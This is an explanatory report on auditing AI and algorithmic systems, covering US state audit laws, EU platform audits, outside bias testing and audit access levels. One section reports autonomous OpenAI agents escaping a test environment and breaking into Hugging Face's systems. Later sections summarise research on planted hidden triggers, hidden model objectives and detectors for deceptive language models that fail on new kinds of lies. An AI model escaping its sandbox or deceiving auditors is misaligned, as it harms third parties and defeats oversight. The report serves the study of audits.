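The organisation Fathom sponsored SB 813, and supporters included Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and the audit firm Eticas, which stands to gain business from the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that the state had no reliable standard for who is qualified to test advanced AI. The trade association TechNet opposed the bill, partly because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes and companies might face incompatible definitions of good practice.

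The original plan would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance and one for companies that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other sector that uses AI. The legislature removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August 2026. California will therefore decide who is fit to audit AI, but it has not set standards for what most audits should check.

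Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification, and that the bill set few objective qualifications for an IVO. An applicant would not need experience of comparable assessments, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The alliance also feared that the clause about lawsuits would push companies into buying "voluntary" audits defensively. It preferred risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies conduct themselves.

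The point about qualifications is sound, because a state designation will impress customers and juries whether or not the organisation deserves it. The agency could still address it by setting demanding criteria. The argument about timing is weaker. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had earlier objected to AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards of conduct. A state will never start if it can't require audits until there are qualified auditors and can't say who is qualified until it requires audits.

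OpenAI is a member of the alliance but took the other side. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed both bills on the company's behalf the day Newsom signed them. He wrote that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some of the bills it was now supporting. The company would still prefer federal rules on assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information.

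### States that require an audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require them to retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

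The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the information they reviewed. The state's attorney general and emergency-management agency can obtain the report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary.

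These terms are stronger than California's on access and on who sees the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor and writes part of the criterion it is audited against. The act requires each developer to adopt and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a company with modest commitments may find it easier to pass the audit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

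The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor would not have to test a model to find that a company followed its testing procedure. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version of the Massachusetts bill lacks the provision. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill will lapse if they do not agree by 5 January 2027. Virginia has so far only asked a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors.

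These measures concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so they would not help the applicant with the career gap. A California bill closer to her case, AB 1018, would have required developers of software for consequential decisions to hire independent auditors and publish a summary of the feedback. In July 2026 the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that several other bills had lost their audit requirements in the legislature.

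### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU has required regular outside audits of large technology companies for longer than any American state has. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its recommendation algorithms pose to fundamental rights or children.

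The platform chooses its auditor, but the firm cannot have provided non-audit services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to provide any in the 12 months after it. The firm also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. Large accounting firms did much of the early work. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. Wikipedia chose a specialist, Holistic AI.

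The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion about any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed to publish one document on time can get the same opinion as one that ignored a serious danger to children. Readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty to see the difference. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must recommend improvements, and within a month the platform has to explain how it will carry them out or why it will not.

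The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the complete report and the reasons for each removal. This is better than leaving redaction entirely to the platform, because the regulators can compare the two versions and object.

An auditor can easily check whether a platform has published its terms of service. But the act also requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which requires judgement. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether an hourly reminder to put the phone down is effective, and an auditor who hopes for ten years of fees has a reason to accept the platform's view. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, these audits therefore fall short of the top grade for control despite the legal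 right of access.

### Accreditation and assurance levels

To check an auditor's competence, a company can look for accreditation, in which a recognised body assesses the auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI. It adds requirements for AI knowledge to the general rules for certifiers and also covers their impartiality. The Business Software Alliance was referring to this kind of international accreditation when it argued against a separate designation for California.

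Accreditation under this standard is good evidence that a firm can review procedures, but weaker evidence that it can find a disparity in a hiring tool, because a certifier can properly approve an employer's management system without calculating selection rates. An employer looking for an auditor should also ask for an example of a statistical audit and the names of the people who would do the work.

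Even a competent and impartial auditor may have had only a few days and a few documents to work with. In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels to make such limits visible in audits of leading AI companies. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would stop a company from presenting a week's review as permanent supervision. The level describes how thorough the audit was, so even a dangerous system could be audited at a high level.

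### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises the narrow terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

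Some of these terms are defensible. A short list of questions can keep a six-day investigation focused, and a report that explained exactly how the agents got in might help someone repeat the attack. Even on restricted terms, an outside investigation can establish facts the company would not have volunteered.

The fixed questions are nonetheless a serious weakness, because investigators often learn what to ask only after seeing some evidence. If the Dutch data protection authority had agreed on seven questions before its childcare benefits investigation and been limited to whatever evidence the tax authority offered, the citizenship indicator might have stayed hidden.

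The redaction term is broader than necessary. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have removed any new finding. SB 813 limits redactions in an IVO's annual report to trade secrets, security, public safety and legal requirements, and requires the IVO to explain them. The same rule would have protected the technical details of the break-in without letting OpenAI remove details because they were embarrassing. Whatever OpenAI removed, readers cannot treat a subject's absence from the report as evidence that nothing went wrong.

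With 18 person-days and no access to the model, the investigation would be hard to place above the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. OpenAI could easily have let the researchers add questions as they went along, had them list every request it refused, and asked an outsider to rule on disputed redactions. Giving them more time and letting them query the model would have been harder, and how much access an investigator needs depends on what she is looking for.

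No law required OpenAI to accept better terms. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting, because it fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The two laws Newsom signed in September would not have forced an investigation either, since both let the company decide whether to hire an auditor. An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework before such an incident, but only in a yearly compliance audit, and not until 2028.

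## Testing a system from outside

Someone who tests a system without its owner's help can choose her own questions and publish whatever she finds, without accepting terms like those OpenAI set for its investigators. But she sees only what an applicant, a customer or a member of the public can see, so she spends much of her time ruling out other explanations for what she observes.

### Methods that need no cooperation

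In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) set out five audit designs that researchers still use as a starting point. The first is a code audit, in which the researcher reads the program. Their example is SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. In 1984 a US regulator ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Few companies disclose this voluntarily, so a code audit usually needs the owner's consent or a legal order.

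The other four designs need neither:

- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what a system showed them, or collect it from their devices.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends a site many queries and saves the results.
- In a sock puppet audit, a program poses as users through invented accounts.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers use the system as the researchers instruct.

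Paired applications are an older method that social scientists developed to study employers and landlords. Records requests rely on a legal right to information instead of on the system's behaviour.

| Method | What it can show | What can mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | Whether changing one trait changes the outcome | The trait may signal something else too | Writing convincing applications; the recipients' time |
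| Test accounts | How the system treats a chosen type of user | New accounts lack a real person's history | Software for each platform; the platform may ban the accounts |
| Scraping | What a site displays, on a large scale | Results vary by time and place, and nothing isolates the cause | Little per query, but some legal risk |
| Data from users | What real people saw | Volunteers may be unusual | Recruiting a varied sample and protecting its privacy |
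| Records requests | How an organisation decided real cases | Records may be missing, redacted or wrong | Small fees and long waits |

Scraping works best for questions about a public catalogue. For example, a journalist at The Atlantic counted 76,897 film genres on Netflix by working through the site's web addresses. Scraping is less useful for identifying causes. If a job site shows worse-paid jobs to visitors from a poor district, the reason could be the site's algorithm or which employers are nearby. Content selected by an algorithm is also "dynamic and ephemeral" (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, 2021), so the tester has to save each page when she sees it.

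Test accounts give a tester more control. She can create two that differ in one trait and run the same searches on both at the same moment. She should also run two identical accounts, because their results will differ a little by chance, and only a larger difference is evidence that the trait affects the results. Invented accounts can test traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status. But they feed false data to the platform, and enough of it could change the behaviour the tester is trying to measure.

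Data from real users avoids that problem, provided the researcher does not rely on users' memories. Sandvig and colleagues report error rates as high as 50% when people's survey answers about their behavior were compared with what they had done. A browser extension that saves pages automatically is more reliable, but it cannot show why two volunteers saw different things.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, partly because a person who follows a script is less likely to break the law than a program that does the same, a legal distinction they found absurd. Crowdsourcing doesn't have to be expensive. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) paid online participants $3 each for about ten minutes' work, so 500 people cost $1,500 before fees.

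Records requests can produce the best evidence because they concern real decisions. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public-records request to a Florida sheriff's office. Public-records laws mostly don't cover private companies, but in the EU anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. The request is free, and an answer is normally due within a month. If a hundred rejected applicants each asked an employer for their scores and pooled the replies, they would have part of the employer's log. That sample would probably over-represent people with a grievance, and it would include no successful applicants.

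Outside tests also burden people who never agreed to take part. A recruiter who reads a fictitious application is wasting her time, whether or not she discriminates. Researchers generally accept this if the question is important and there is no other way to answer it. In 2001 a Columbia University business professor studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. A tester of hiring software should at least withdraw successful applications immediately, so that no real applicant loses an interview to a fictitious one.

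### A test with 1,000 matched pairs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether employers who use a hiring tool treat women worse than men. She writes 1,000 different résumés and submits each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, tossing a coin to choose which goes first. She counts an invitation to an interview as a success.

| | Woman's version succeeds | Woman's version fails |
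|---|---|---|
| Man's version succeeds | 140 | 60 |
| Man's version fails | 35 | 765 |

In 905 pairs the name made no visible difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 95:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 35)² ÷ (60 + 35) = 625 ÷ 95 ≈ 6.6

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man's version succeeded, and c is the number in which only the woman's did. If names had no effect, each of the 95 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur about 1% of the time.

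Pairing makes the test more sensitive because most of the variation between applicants comes from the quality of their résumés, and both applicants in a pair have the same résumé. If the tester had treated her results as two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, with success rates of 20% and 17.5%, the z-score would have been only 1.4.

The result is good evidence that the name affected the outcome on average. The best estimate of the effect is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.4. McNemar's statistic does not show whether that effect is large. The impact ratio in this table is 0.88. If both versions had succeeded in only 15 pairs instead of 140, the success rates would have been 7.5% and 5% and the ratio 0.67, but McNemar's statistic would still have been 6.6.

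The test also does not identify 60 victims, because some pairs would have split by chance even without discrimination, as the 35 that favoured the woman suggest. The tester sees only the final decision, so the test cannot separate the software's contribution from the recruiter's. If the 1,000 pairs went to 1,000 employers, the result describes the average employer and proves nothing about any particular one. A name can also suggest a person's age or social class, so the tester should use several names for each sex.

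The biggest limitation is that a tool can pass this test and still disadvantage women. In the case of the applicant with the career gap, the employer's tool might ignore names completely but mark down everyone who has taken time off to raise a child, so that women lose more interviews than men. To detect that, the tester would have to add a gap to one résumé in each pair and then find out from other data how many more women than men have one.

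### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Gender Shades, an MIT project, is the best-known case of researchers testing commercial products from outside and later checking whether the companies had improved them. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, whom they had classified by sex and skin type. Each product was wrong about at most 1% of lighter-skinned men but at least 20% of darker-skinned women.

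The researchers published these results in early 2018 and named the companies. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' then-current software and added two more companies. They published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
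| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal in little more than a year. The two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates close to those the named companies had started with, which suggests that publicity made a difference. Alexander and colleagues cite this as a public audit that prompted improvements. The evidence is limited because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point.

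The companies also knew which test they had failed, and a developer can improve a system's results on portraits of politicians without making it equally accurate on blurred security camera images. IBM had announced that its new version was wrong about only 3.5% of darker-skinned women in a similar set of photographs, about a fifth of the error rate that outsiders measured. That difference is a good reason for outsiders to repeat a test after a company says it has fixed the problem.

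An accuracy test also doesn't assess whether the product's purpose is justified. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex, even though by then the feature made few mistakes on this benchmark.

### Facebook's job advertisements

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's advertising system, which nobody can query directly, by buying job advertisements and looking at the audience figures. According to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*, the first test, in 2021, used four advertisements for real vacancies, and the only instruction was to show them to adults in the UK. Arab News reported that men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

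Global Witness then ran similar tests in France, the Netherlands and four other countries. The French and Dutch advertisements ran for two days at a time between February and April 2023 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*). Global Witness chose the setting under which Facebook shows an advertisement to the people most likely to click on it (Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm*, 2023). According to the resulting Dutch complaint, women made up 97% of the audience for receptionist jobs and men 96% of the audience for mechanic jobs (Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*).

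A surplus of male users on Facebook cannot explain the results, because it would make every advertisement lean towards men, and the advertisements for mechanics and receptionists leaned in opposite directions. The wording is also an unlikely cause, since the advertisements used neutral text and pictures. The pattern also varied by country. In India, only 39% of the people who saw the psychologist advertisement were women, which is what one would expect if the algorithm learned from local behaviour.

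Other explanations remain. Women may click less often on advertisements for mechanics, in which case the algorithm was doing what the advertiser had asked. Other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, which would leave cheap job advertisements with a mostly male audience. There are also more qualified mechanics among men than among women. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) explains that US employment law can excuse a skewed audience if it reflects real differences in qualifications.

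Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues at the University of Southern California designed a test to address that defence. They paired advertisements for jobs that need the same qualifications but attract different workforces. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to relatively more men and the Instacart one to relatively more women, which a difference in driving skills cannot explain.

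On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a statement from the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, Global Witness's research was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

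The outside test succeeded in the Dutch case because of who bore the burden of proof. Only Meta knew how often men and women had clicked and what other advertisers had bid, so an outsider who had to rule out every other explanation would have lost. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the burden of proof in audits to that in statistical tests. A statistical test starts from a default assumption, as a court starts from a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. The outside test reversed the default, so Meta had to explain its own system.

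Meta admitted that a user's sex could be one of the algorithm's inputs, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The complainants' lawyer, Berty Bannor, said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the research had also found differences by age, but that the institute had not found age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

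France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached the same conclusion about sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options" (NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Neither decision is binding, but a Dutch court that heard the case would have to consider the institute's findings.

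### Testing language models

Language models are easier to test than Facebook because anyone can send them as many test cases as they can pay for. In their November 2026 audit, Alexander and colleagues looked for bias in everyday decisions that an AI agent might make for its user. They took activities from a US survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable options. In one scenario, the options are to give a feverish child medicine or to call a nurse.

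A model invented 20 characters for each group in a comparison, such as men, women and non-binary people, and gave them names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then chose an option in a scenario as each character. The researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose an option, and kept the scenario if chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. They collected 506 cases from 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or political views. In 20 cases that offered a choice between a formal channel, such as an online form, and an informal one, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

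The 506 cases do not show how common bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. If a scenario produced no gap, they could have the model write up to three more. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, an unbiased model would fail by chance in up to 19% of combinations (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19), or about 150 of the 804. Chance therefore cannot account for most of the 506 cases, but it may account for a good number of them, and the results don't show which ones.

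The design is also less controlled than a paired test. The characters differ in background and personality as well as in group, so a gap could arise when the model invents them or when it makes the choice. An auditor of a hiring tool should change only the name on the résumé and run each version several times.

Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 people which cases most deserved investigation. Participants sometimes dismissed a disparity because it matched their own expectations. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another considered it realistic. Volunteers can help auditors consider a wider range of problems, but they may overlook stereotypes they share.

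### The legal position of outside testers

Most large websites forbid automated data collection and fake accounts in their terms of service. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking those terms was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to a computer. Sandvig and colleagues wrote in 2014 that one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

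Researchers who break a website's terms to test it now face much less legal risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government in 2016 over their right to test job sites with invented profiles, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had misused a database he was entitled to open. An appeals court held the following year that scraping public pages probably does not violate the act. Getting past a password or a technical block is still legally risky.

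A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the tester's accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, and a commission official replied that the agreement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research. A tester should therefore not rely on an account she cannot do without, and should save her evidence before she contacts the company.

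EU law gives some researchers a positive right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to the same large platforms and search engines as the act's yearly audits, and it has two routes:

- **Public data:** researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can obtain data that is publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts and their view counts.
- **Non-public data:** researchers attached to a research organisation can apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then orders the platform to provide the data. This route opened in October 2025.

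On both routes, the researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Cen and Alur point out that this access lets researchers check for problems that regulators may not consider. In the Facebook case, for example, researchers could ask for clicks and bids by sex, which would help show why so few women saw the advertisements for mechanics. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides.

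Platforms have not always complied. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data, including through terms that banned eligible researchers from scraping.

Article 40 covers LinkedIn, which is large enough to qualify, but not the typical vendor of résumé-ranking software or the employers who buy it. Anyone testing that software from outside still has to rely on paired applications and on what rejected applicants can find out about themselves.

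## Examining a system from inside

An auditor with the owner's cooperation, or with a regulator's legal powers, can get records that an outside tester can't. She can find out what a hiring tool's score predicts, run old applications through the tool again and watch recruiters use it. She also risks spending her time on whatever the company chooses to show her, so before she starts she needs to decide what she will check and what will count as proof.

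### The steps of an inside audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt a procedure from financial auditing that they call a criterion audit. The auditor turns a law or standard into criteria, which are conditions that the evidence can clearly meet or fail. "The company has calculated selection rates by sex and can justify its definition of selection" is specific enough to be a criterion, while "The tool is fair" is too vague. The auditor then learns how the system works, reviews the company's documents against each criterion and verifies the evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report and certifies whether the system passed.

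The auditor can test the system herself, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or check tests that the company has run, which they call indirect verification. They prefer indirect verification because it costs less when a company has dozens of algorithms and because, they argue, an auditor may be too close to her own tests to judge them impartially. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. All six authors work for BABL AI, which sells audits based on this method. Their point about impartiality is weak, because a colleague can review the auditor's tests, whereas under indirect verification a test the company chose not to run may never be run.

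In practice, an inside audit has seven steps:

1. Agree the criteria.
2. Map the whole decision process.
3. Inspect the data and labels.
4. Rerun the model on real and altered cases.
5. Compare results for subgroups.
6. Examine how staff use the output.
7. Trace complaints back to individual decisions.

Mapping the process can change what the auditor measures. Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. An auditor who knows this can count the candidates on the first page as selected, even if the software officially rejects nobody.

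*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's child-welfare model, which officials presented as a measure of a child's vulnerability. The auditors found that the model's label, the recorded answer it learned to predict, was a particular administrative intervention. The model also missed 27% of the children who were separated. The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores (1.0, against 0.78 for other children). Leaving the trait out only made the disparity harder to monitor, so an auditor comparing subgroups may need data that the model never used.

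The sixth step matters because staff can create a disparity that the software did not. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of men and 27% of women, an impact ratio of 0.9. If recruiters then interview two-thirds of the recommended men but only half of the recommended women, 20% of men and 13.5% of women get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.68. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit designed to catch such effects. The audit compared groups at different stages of recruitment, using five years of real decisions from a public employment agency.

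Complaints help auditors find faults that don't show up in averages. If one applicant reports that the software misread her dates of employment, the auditor can search the log for other CVs with the same layout and check whether the software misread those too.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can test depends on what the company lets her see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it adds |
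|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter cases and see the outputs | Whether changing an input changes the result |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability behind an answer | How close a decision was |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model, but not copy it | Almost everything in the next row, with less risk of a leak |
| White-box | Read, copy and retrain the model | Which internal features produce a result, and what further training brings out |
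| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the company knew |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels. A company could hand over all its documents and still refuse to let the auditor query the model. Cen and Alur argue that such access would not be enough, because developers can train many models from the same data, and these may differ in accuracy and fairness. They therefore consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. It reveals few trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse her tests after the developer rebuilds the model.

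They also accept that black-box access leaves some things hidden, such as what the developers intended. Around 2017, part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted posts that made people angry. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have read the weight directly and asked the company to justify it.

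### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors often need white-box and outside-the-box access. An auditor with only black-box access can try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess where the faults are and will probably miss a rare one, such as a hidden trigger that someone planted during training. A company that knows her test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

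With white-box access, an auditor can use software to calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which is much more efficient than trying inputs at random. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability comes back after the developer tried to remove it.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which the chatbot does not tailor its answers, but it might still do so in the next one. An auditor with white-box access can test whether the model's internal activity reveals if the user is conservative or liberal. If it does not, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

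Companies worry that such access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work in a secure room at the company, as international nuclear inspectors work on site, or run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the model. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have them run on the real ones.

The argument about what white-box access makes possible is persuasive, but it includes no measurement of how much an audit improves with each level of access. Many of the techniques are meant to find rare failures or hidden abilities, which matter more in a chatbot than in a model that scores benefit claims on 15 characteristics.

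### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many of the model's answers it received, and the auditor's size, which represented computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

| Task | Models audited | Answers available | What helped most |
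|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More answers and more computing power |
| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Seeing inside the model |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Seeing one internal layer |

In the first experiment, the simulated auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing more of the model's answers reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. This is unsurprising, since the difference is calculated from the model's outputs. An auditor calculating selection rates for a hiring tool should therefore ask for another year of decisions before asking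 for the model's parameters.

The second experiment simulated a dishonest company. When the auditor submitted a case, the company sometimes ran the model on a different case and passed off the result as the answer. The researchers made this hard to spot by choosing a similar case with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

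An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power she had. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Greater access made the difference, but the average still reached only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. A company could also fabricate the internal data. The auditor is better protected if she runs the model herself, because the company then cannot swap the cases.

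In the third experiment, the researchers used conversations in which language models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The detector's average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although detection kept improving with access to more layers for Mistral, one of the four models.

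The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made this worse, probably because the detectors had learned details specific to the original kind of lie. An auditor who relied on such a detector could confidently misjudge a model that lied in a new way.

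These results support Casper and colleagues on manipulation and lies but not on simple fairness gaps, and they suggest that a little internal access can be nearly as useful as a lot. However, the experiments tested only whether observing a model's internal activity helps an auditor. Much of Casper and colleagues' case depends on other kinds of access, including the model's parameters, the ability to retrain it, its training data and company documents. Goyal and colleagues cite another exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

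The simulations also leave open how well the findings apply to ordinary audits. The classifiers in the first two experiments had only five inputs and used invented data, and the researchers knew the correct answers, which real auditors often don't. Two audits of Dutch welfare-fraud models show how much that matters.

### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year, the city selected the highest-ranked people, 1,000 on average, for investigation. Some had to provide bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model used in 2020 and 2021.

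It took the journalists nearly two years to get what they needed. The city gave them the source code, a list of the model's 315 variables and eventually the model itself. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds but sent charts summarising each variable. The city had accidentally included the real records, without names, in the code behind the charts.

The journalists could then measure how personal traits affected the scores. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both through the model. They treated the top 10% of scores in the original data as high-risk. With everything else unchanged, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to be in it. When the journalists changed several traits at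 once, a migrant mother was over five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be high-risk.

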